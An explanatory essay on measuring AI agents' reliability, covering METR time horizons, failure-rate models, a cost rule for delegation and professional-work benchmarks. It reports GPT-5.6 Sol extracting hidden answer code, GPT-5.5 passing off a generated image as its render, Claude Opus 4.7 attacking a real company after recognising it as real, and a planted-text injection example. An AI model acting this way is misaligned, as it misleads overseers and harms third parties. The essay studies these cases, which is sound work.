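A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so "two hours" means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and a colleague who knew the project might need much less. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task.

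The horizons have grown quickly. The first four rows below come from estimates METR published in January 2026 with an enlarged set of tasks. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
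| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the January estimates, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter, so the 89 days may be slightly too short.

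The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because few of METR's tasks are long enough for the model to fail at them. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating makes the newest measurements harder still to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the AI model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

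| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. For someone deciding whether to hand over a task, the standard method is the most sensible of the three, because a user who wants working software gains nothing from an agent that finds the answer key. If anything, a cheating attempt is worse than an ordinary failure because it can look like success.

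METR has since put more weight on other evidence. Its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than those on METR's tasks. So an employer shouldn't assume from a 12-hour horizon that an agent can do 12-hour jobs in general.

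### A constant rate of failure

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so they need to know how far a task must shrink before the agent becomes reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple answer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of success is then

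P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

which is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives

*t* = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

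so the 80% horizon is about 0.32*h* and the 99% horizon about 0.014*h*. Each further nine of reliability divides the length by about ten. Ord calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of 89 days, the delay would be about a year and a half.

One would expect this curve if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole. Ord therefore took the curve's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. This evidence is fairly weak, because other processes can produce a similar curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same formula to mathematical programming puzzles and found that real AI models came close to it, even though many of those puzzles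 depend on one good insight rather than a long run of error-free steps.

### Why Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit

Ord's formula fits METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. On its original set of tasks, METR put the agent's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, it predicts a 6% failure rate, while METR's curve gives 20%.

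Some of the gap may come from the measurement. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and at the bottom of that range the formula gives an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's curve is also sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten it and lower the 80% horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could be steeper. Other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Even doubling Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would only bring it to 54 minutes, so the choice of curve probably isn't the whole explanation.

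Another possibility is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. An agent that misunderstands the instructions may fail almost at once, while one that understands them may then have little trouble. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

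With *k* = 1 this is Ord's original formula, and with *k* below 1 the rate of failure falls over time. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Applied to a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the two versions give quite different predictions:

| Prediction | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 27-minute task | 94% | 85% |
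| 80% horizon | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 10% | 24% |

The estimate from the falling rate is closer to METR's 27 minutes but still doesn't match it. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained its results, and was puzzled to find its *k* was similar to that of other agents. He now calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain, because curves that fit the data about equally well can give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty.

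Recovery from errors could make an agent's failure rate fall during a task, but only if the agent recovers better later in the task. An agent that repaired the same share of its mistakes throughout would have a longer half-life, but its 80% horizon would still be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. People may recover better than agents do. Ord noted that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 per cent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would have left them at about 6 per cent. Differences in ability among the testers could also explain this, if the better ones accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

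Tasks vary in much the same way, and Ord noted in 2025 that this could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose that 55 per cent of tasks suit Opus 4.5 and have a half-life of 34 hours, while the other 45 per cent have a half-life of 33 minutes. Averaging the two groups gives 80 per cent success at 27 minutes and 50 per cent at 4 hours 49 minutes, the same figures METR measured, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. These groups are invented to fit the measurements, but they show that uneven difficulty alone can explain the gap.

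There is good evidence that tasks of similar length vary in difficulty for an AI agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every such task, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time.

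Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whether the rate of failure falls, stays constant or rises within a task can't be determined from a curve like METR's for Opus 4.5. Repeated runs can help because, if each task has its own constant rate, two runs of it are as likely to both succeed as one run of a similar task twice as long. Zhao compared pairs of runs in METR's data and found no evidence that the rate falls. For the five leading models in the older data, the results suggested that it rises, as it would if errors compounded. The apparent rise depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and with the newer data it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it.

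Uneven difficulty across tasks looks like the best-supported part of the explanation. What happens within a task is still unclear, and finding out would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Employers can already act on the unevenness, because an agent that succeeds 50 per cent of the time on average may be quite dependable on some kinds of task and hopeless on others, and a few repeated trials can help show which are which.

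### The cost rule

An agent doesn't have to be as reliable as a person to be worth using, because it is usually much cheaper. Handing over a task pays if the agent's cost, plus checking, plus the expected cost of redoing failed work, plus the expected loss from missed errors, is less than the cost of having a person do it:

*a* + *c* + *f* *s* *r* + *f* (1 − *s*) *L* < *H*

Here *a* is the cost of running the agent, *c* the cost of checking, *f* the chance that the agent fails, *s* the share of failures that the checker catches, *r* the cost of redoing the task, *L* the loss from a missed failure and *H* the cost of having a person do the task.

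Suppose a task costs $200 when a person does it. An agent does it for $10, and checking the agent's work costs $25. The agent fails 20 per cent of the time. The checker catches 80 per cent of those failures, and a person redoes each caught failure for $200.

| Expected cost | Missed error costs $1,000 | Missed error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $10 | $10 |
| Checking | $25 | $25 |
| Redoing caught failures (0.2 × 0.8 × $200) | $32 | $32 |
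| Missed errors (0.2 × 0.2 × *L*) | $40 | $200 |
| Total | $107 | $267 |

The agent saves $93 a task in the first case and loses $67 in the second, although it does the work equally well in both. The employer breaks even when a missed error costs $3,325. When a missed error costs $5,000, the employer could still save money if the checker caught at least 87 per cent of failures, or if the agent failed less than about 14 per cent of the time.

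Without a check, the agent costs $10 plus 20 per cent of the cost of an error. In the first case that comes to $210, which is more than the person costs. But if an error cost less than about $356, skipping the check and accepting the occasional bad result would be cheaper than checking.

The comparison above favours the person in one respect, because it assumes that their work is perfect. If people make an unnoticed $5,000 error in 2 per cent of tasks, the average cost of using a person is $300. The agent's total also rises, to $283, because a person sometimes redoes its work, but the agent is then cheaper.

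It probably makes sense to pass a task to a person after the agent has failed it once or twice. If every attempt has the same independent 20 per cent chance of failing, rerunning the agent until the checker accepts the result costs about $89 in the first case, less than the original $107 with a person redoing the failures. But if the agent always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and never succeeds on the other 20 per cent, the average cost rises to $263, because each rerun of an impossible task gives the checker another chance to miss the error, and eventually a bad result gets through. METR's repeated runs look more like this second pattern than like independent failures.

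### How long a task to hand over

The cost rule also sets a maximum task length, because the chance of failure grows with length. If all the costs in the example grow in proportion to the human time, a missed error always costs either 5 or 25 times as much as the person's work. The table shows the longest task worth handing to Opus 4.5 on this assumption, first by Ord's original formula and then by a METR-type curve through the model's two measured horizons.

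| Cost of a missed error | Highest acceptable failure rate | Ord's constant rate | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the human cost | 46% | 4 hours 16 minutes | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| 25 times the human cost | 14% | 64 minutes | 13 minutes |

The two curves roughly agree for tasks where errors cost little, and the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to what an agent can usefully do there. An employer needs high reliability when errors are expensive, and the curves' estimates then differ almost fivefold, so the dispute about their shape matters most for those tasks. Better measurements may not come soon, because METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be highly sensitive to a few broken ones.

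### Why tasks that are cheap to check go first

In the $107 example, the employer could spend up to $118 on checking before it became cheaper to use a person. Good tests check code in seconds at almost no cost, and the agent can run them and fix the code before anyone looks at it. If checking cost $5 and caught 95 per cent of failures, the total would fall from $107 to $63. But suppose the task is a legal memo, and a lawyer has to read most of the cited cases to check the argument. If that costs $120, the total is $202 and a person is cheaper, even though the agent fails no more often than it does at coding.

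This helps to explain why programming was among the first kinds of work that people handed to agents on a large scale. Programmers had already written good tests to catch one another's mistakes. But tests only catch the failures that their authors thought of. An agent can also work towards passing the tests instead of solving the problem, which makes the tests look more reliable than they are. In its intermediate submissions, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol included code that would reveal a task's hidden tests.

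People can also get worse at checking as they do more of it. Shavit and colleagues warn that someone who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly, and that approval can become a "rubber stamp". If a tired checker catches 50 per cent of failures instead of 80, the $107 total rises to $155 for a reason the invoice doesn't show.

A second AI model can do some of the checking. Shavit and colleagues say that using the same model to review all the agent's output may double the computing cost, or more if the reviewer also writes out its reasoning. In the example, doubling would add $10, still less than the $25 for a person. A smaller model is cheaper, and recognising a mistake may be easier than doing the work correctly, but a small model may miss errors that a larger one would catch. The reviewer can also fail on the same inputs as the agent, so its catch rate on ordinary mistakes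 may be a poor guide to its catch rate on unusual ones.

### Where the rule fails

The calculation depends on the agent's error rate, which employers often don't know. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* points out that testing before deployment covers only some of the situations an agent will meet, and that there is no standard measure of agents' performance. Demonstrating a low error rate also takes many trials. An agent that completes 50 tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent. It would take about 300 flawless tasks to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and then only for tasks like those in the trial.

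The share of failures that the checker catches is harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of the errors that were missed. An employer can estimate it by having an expert redo a random sample of accepted work from scratch. This is expensive but needn't happen often, and without it the employer may well think the agent is good when the checker is missing its errors.

Suppose the agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. This adds $100 to the expected cost of each task, raising the total from $107 to $207 and reversing the decision. Yet there is a 97 per cent chance that no such loss would occur in a trial of 300 tasks. A large company might be able to absorb the loss, while a small firm could go bankrupt long before savings on other tasks made up for it. Shavit and colleagues say that some decisions, such as a large and irreversible payment, may be too important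 to delegate if there is even a small chance of error.

The rule also goes wrong when someone else bears some of the loss. Suppose that a missed error costs $5,000, of which the company pays $1,000 and its customers the rest. The company calculates that handing over the task costs it $107, so it does so and saves $93. The full cost is $267, which leaves the company and its customers together $67 worse off each time. Making the company liable for the other $4,000 would change its decision, but more accurate measurement wouldn't, because it has already calculated its own costs correctly.

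## What agents have achieved on real work

Tests on professional work can give employers a rough first estimate of how often an agent will fail, but the results vary widely from test to test. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, produced work at least as good as a professional's on 84.9 per cent of the tasks in one test and 6.3 per cent of the projects in another. Both tests date from 2025.

### Tasks written by professionals

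The high score comes from GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices, following standards it is expected to find online. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

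Other professionals in the same occupation judged the work on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The work could still contain clues to who had done it, because each company's models have a distinctive style and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the judges rated as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. That is slightly further from equality than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals competed and tied with probability *t*, each would win or tie with probability

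(1 + *t*)/2

If 14 per cent of comparisons are ties, a model equal to humans would score 57 per cent, counting both wins and ties. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that level by February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. The 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's launch figures, which also give 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI designed the test and reports these scores itself, although its original paper ranked a competitor's model first. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 scored 82.3 per cent, less than the ordinary version, so a difference of two or three points probably means little.

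Some of the early failures were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the agent to check its work, partly by converting its files to images and inspecting them. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors also fell, but only from 86 to 64 per cent.

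GDPval tests a fairly narrow kind of substitution. The prompt contains all the context, and the agent gets no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need much unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. They also found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context, and they note that working out what the task is often takes effort in real life. Brand and Burnham note that about 5 per cent of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. For example, an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 is easier to write once the half-year is over.

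### Projects that clients paid for

The low score comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built mostly from work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of earlier work and kept 240 of the 550 projects they collected. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

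One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it passes. The work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The table gives some of the rates from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

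| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0, the best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent. The difference hardly matters, because with 240 projects the uncertainty range is about 12 to 21 per cent. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead is probably real.

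The sixfold rise since launch reflects both better models and better working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the original agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would. More time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had already received both and passed only 9 projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two, mainly because its output costs more.

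The same page gives examples of the remaining failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone looked amateurish. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator. It should have been rendered from the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

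At launch, evaluators most often rejected work for poor quality, which they cited in 45.6 per cent of failures. In 35.7 per cent of failures the work was incomplete, such as a truncated video or missing files. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

RLI is a closer test of real substitution than GDPval, because someone paid for most of the work in it. But it leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or waiting to see results, as well as back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web viewer. Agents do relatively well at software, so the automation rate for all remote work may be higher than RLI's.

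The human work in the comparison is also unusually strong, because freelancers chose which old projects to sell and Mazeika and colleagues then removed the unsuitable ones. A second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first one's work, and nobody knows how often they would fail. Fable 5's 15.8 per cent should therefore be compared with a human score somewhat below 100 per cent.

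### Why the scores are so far apart

The most obvious explanation is length, since RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. Brand and Burnham thought in February 2026 that this was part of the reason. They also compared a third test, APEX-Agents, which uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
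| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models | Experts wrote them | Mostly freelancers' past projects |
| Usual output | Short text answers | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Files supplied | Many irrelevant ones | Only what is needed | Only what is needed |
| Judge | AI model with a list of facts to check | Professionals | Human evaluators |
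| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The shortest tasks do not have the highest scores. The Center for AI Safety later found that this is also true within RLI, where agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time projects had taken people. Agents could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Time horizons work fairly well for software tasks, but they don't describe this kind of work.

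The type of output looks more important. A language model can reread a report it has written, but to check an animation it has to operate a video program and interpret what is on the screen, which current agents do less well. Agents also have to use less capable software because, as Brand and Burnham point out, Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on RLI's Linux desktop.

GDPval and RLI both count a tie as a success, but a GDPval judge only has to decide which piece of work is better. If both have faults, the agent can win with work the judge would have sent back. An RLI evaluator must also decide whether a client would accept the result, so one missing file can be enough to fail it. Brand and Burnham say little is known about whether GDPval's judges thought like paying customers or went by superficial features.

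It would be fairly easy to find out how much the standard matters by asking GDPval's judges whether they would accept each piece of work, as well as which one they preferred. If acceptance rates were close to 85 per cent, most of the difference between the tests would have to come from the work itself. Until someone does this, GDPval is probably the better guide for an employer whose work consists of reports and spreadsheets, and RLI for one who commissions animation.

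### How far to trust the judges

Human judgement is the main cost of both tests, and it is less certain than a single percentage suggests. GDPval's professionals agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and RLI's evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. When RLI launched, however, nearly every project failed, so two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would have agreed about 95 per cent of the time. At Fable 5's pass rate, the same guessing would produce only 73 per cent agreement, so high agreement on the newer models' work would be much better evidence that the standard is clear.

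AI judges are cheaper than human evaluators, and the Center for AI Safety tried to build one for RLI. This agent opens the AI's work and the human's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators', then used it to evaluate two newer models.

| Agents judged | Human evaluators | AI judge |
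|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help to track progress. But it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to hand over a task, since about two thirds of GPT-5.5's apparent successes would actually be failures. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because it can't operate professional software well enough to find the faults. Another possible reason is that the newer agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it or the budget ran out, which could make the work especially good at getting another AI's approval.

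Many companies would like one AI model to check another's work, but the share of errors the checker catches in an old model's work may not hold for that model's successor.

### Old warnings about benchmarks

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined the main tests of AI agents and found several faults that made the scores a poor guide for anyone who wanted to use an agent. Developers have since corrected some of these faults.

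One fault was that the tests ignored cost. An agent can often raise its score just by trying again. AlphaCode, an AI system for programming contests, solved almost no problems at the first attempt, but over 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 per cent with a million. Some rankings now report cost next to performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index but cost about 40 per cent as much per task.

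RLI's main ranking still shows only the automation rate. The cost rule for handing over a task gives a rough idea of what is missing. If checking is free and catches every failure, an attempt is worth making when it costs less than

*pH*

where *p* is the agent's chance of success and *H* is the freelancer's price. For Fable 5 and the average project, that is 0.158 × $633, or about $100. Its budget was $150, although most projects probably cost less than that. For a project at the median price of $200, the attempt would have to cost less than $32. So even the best agent on the list may not have saved money on typical RLI projects, before anyone counts the time spent checking.

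Kapoor's group also objected to shortcuts. WebArena is a test in which agents carry out 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit. In 2024 the leading agent, STeP, completed 35.8 per cent of them, partly because its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the test. To find a user's profile, for instance, it added a particular ending to the web address, which would have failed if the site had changed its addresses. The group recommended that test developers keep some tasks secret, and hold back entire types of task if the test is meant to cover a whole domain. Of the 17 tests they reviewed, 7 had no secret tasks and no stated plan to add any.

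RLI follows this advice by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private. All 480 APEX-Agents tasks and the 220 GDPval tasks used for the original scores are public. Keeping tasks private also protects a test less than it used to, because an agent can now find a shortcut during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in METR's evaluation, and GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is a similar problem in commissioned work. To prevent this, someone has to examine how the agent got its result.

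The warning about error bars largely applies to RLI too, because repeating runs is expensive. In 2024, a single run on a test of over 2,000 programming tasks could cost more than $8,000, so researchers rarely repeated runs. At $150 per project, one run of Fable 5 on RLI could cost up to $36,000, not including the evaluators' pay.

Test set-ups also still differ. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks agents on 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and its leading entries use different scaffolds. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 per cent of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 per cent. Gemini passes only four more tasks than Astra, and the scaffold could account for that. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, though a company that buys the model and scaffold together may not care which is responsible for the result.

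Finally, most tests measure an agent working alone. In GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, the agent receives one set of instructions and is graded on what it returns. This is a fair way to test whether agents can replace people, but it probably underestimates what a person and an agent can do together. For example, a freelancer could have told Fable 5 to fix the prongs on the ring. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on difficult programming problems from 0 to over 86 per cent.

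### From finished tasks to useful output

The two main tests also imply very different savings of human time. Suppose that a person spends one hour checking the agent's work, always judges it correctly, and redoes the whole task if the agent has failed. The expected human time is then

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

where *c* is the checking time, *p* is the agent's chance of success and *T* is the time the task takes without an agent.

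| Test and agent | Success rate | Hours without agent | Hours with agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 7 | 4.7 | 1.5 times |
| GDPval, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 7 | 2.1 | 3.4 times |
| RLI, Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 28.9 | 29.2 | None |
| RLI, Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 28.9 | 25.3 | 1.1 times |

These figures are too low in that a person can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, but too high in that no checker is perfect and an hour may not be enough for a large project. Patwardhan and colleagues made similar calculations for OpenAI's models and found that trying the model first could save experts time and money.

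Even with an accurate figure of this kind, an employer would not know how much more useful work the organisation would produce. In the hospital study of radiologists, for example, scans per person rose far more than the total number of scans. Researchers have several explanations for why gains on tasks might not lead to similar gains in output, and these explanations lead to different advice.

The tests cover only the middle of the work, starting after someone has written a complete brief and stopping when the agent hands in a result. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with perfect scores would not replace people in these occupations, who would instead spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. If they are right, an employer will gain more from preparing better briefs and quicker checks than from buying a slightly better model.

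Another explanation is that agents finish less than they appear to. RLI evaluators can compare the agent's work with a freelancer's, but an ordinary client has nothing to compare it with and may not know how to open a 3D model. Partial success can also be mistaken for full success. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon has an overall score of 77.4 per cent but a pass rate of 45.9 per cent. Snorkel AI's overall score presumably gives credit for partly finished tasks, but a client may have little use for a partly finished tax return.

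In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025), who both work at the AI governance company Monitaur, argue that the fit between an agent and the organisation matters most. They say a general model's training can't include a company's private details, so high scores on general tests don't establish that an agent will work there. In their view, the agent's users have to define success and test for it. Benthall and Clark add that once users have done this, a smaller and simpler model could often replace the language model.

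The first part of this argument is convincing, and it fits the finding that GDPval scores fell when models had less context. The second part seems too optimistic for much professional work, because people can't always say in advance what would count as success. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes for each RLI project. But work could satisfy the scheme and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead. Benthall and Clark's approach should work better for tasks with stable rules, such as sorting insurance claims.

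Another possible explanation is that agents are already useful enough but organisations have not yet adapted to them. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because companies had to change their procedures. The same may well be true of agents, but this explanation is the hardest to test, because a company can always blame a disappointing result on not having waited long enough.

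Freelance work would be a good place to look for evidence, because each project has a client, a price and a result. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reported larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. That fits the idea that people still have plenty to do when AI is used, but it doesn't show why. To find out, a company could follow a sample of tasks from the first request to the final use and record the hours people spend briefing the AI and checking and fixing its work. Long briefings would point to missing context, and frequent fixes would point to poor work. Good work that nobody used would point to a problem in the organisation.

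## How tool use turns mistakes into harm

When an agent in the Remote Labor Index produced a bad animation, the evaluators rejected it and nobody was worse off, because the agent could only submit files and people checked them before anyone used them. An agent that can spend money or change a live database acts before anyone has checked its work, so a similar mistake can make somebody lose money or data.

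Shavit and colleagues distinguish three ways that an agent can cause trouble. A *failure* is when the agent doesn't achieve an objective, or does so in an unsatisfactory or harmful way. A *vulnerability* is when an attacker can take over the agent or undermine it. An *abuse* is when someone uses the agent for a harmful purpose. Chatbots can have all of these problems too, but tools change what happens next, as some invented examples show:

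| | Chatbot without tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Suggests a command that would delete the wrong folder | Deletes the wrong folder |
| Vulnerability | Gives a false summary of a web page because of text an attacker planted there | Emails the user's files to the attacker because of the planted text |
| Abuse | Writes a fake invoice for a fraudster | Sends fake invoices to 10,000 companies and answers their replies |

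The more directly the system acts, the less chance anyone has to notice that it has the wrong folder. In a case of abuse, the fraudster is the one reading the chatbot's output and doesn't want to stop it, so tools mainly increase how much harm one person can do.

Chan and colleagues treat agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs, and several incidents from 2026 support this. The agents involved were good at reaching goals and were not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. The problems came from the goals they had or the means they used.

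### What the instructions leave out

An agent has to fill in whatever its user leaves unspecified. Shavit and colleagues point out that people don't want to explain everything about themselves to get help with a cake, so an agent needs sensible defaults, such as assuming its user would rather not spend money. Users also tend to leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

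Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. A human contestant would probably have assumed that companies outside the exercise were off limits, but nobody had told the models this because nobody thought they could reach any.

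| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public software registry, and through it a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
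| An internal research model (one run) | A company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view seems right for the early part of each run, when the models had false information from their own developer and little to contradict it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning in all four of its runs. In two of them, it then concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

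Only the newest of the models stopped, which may mean newer models respond better to such evidence. But Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

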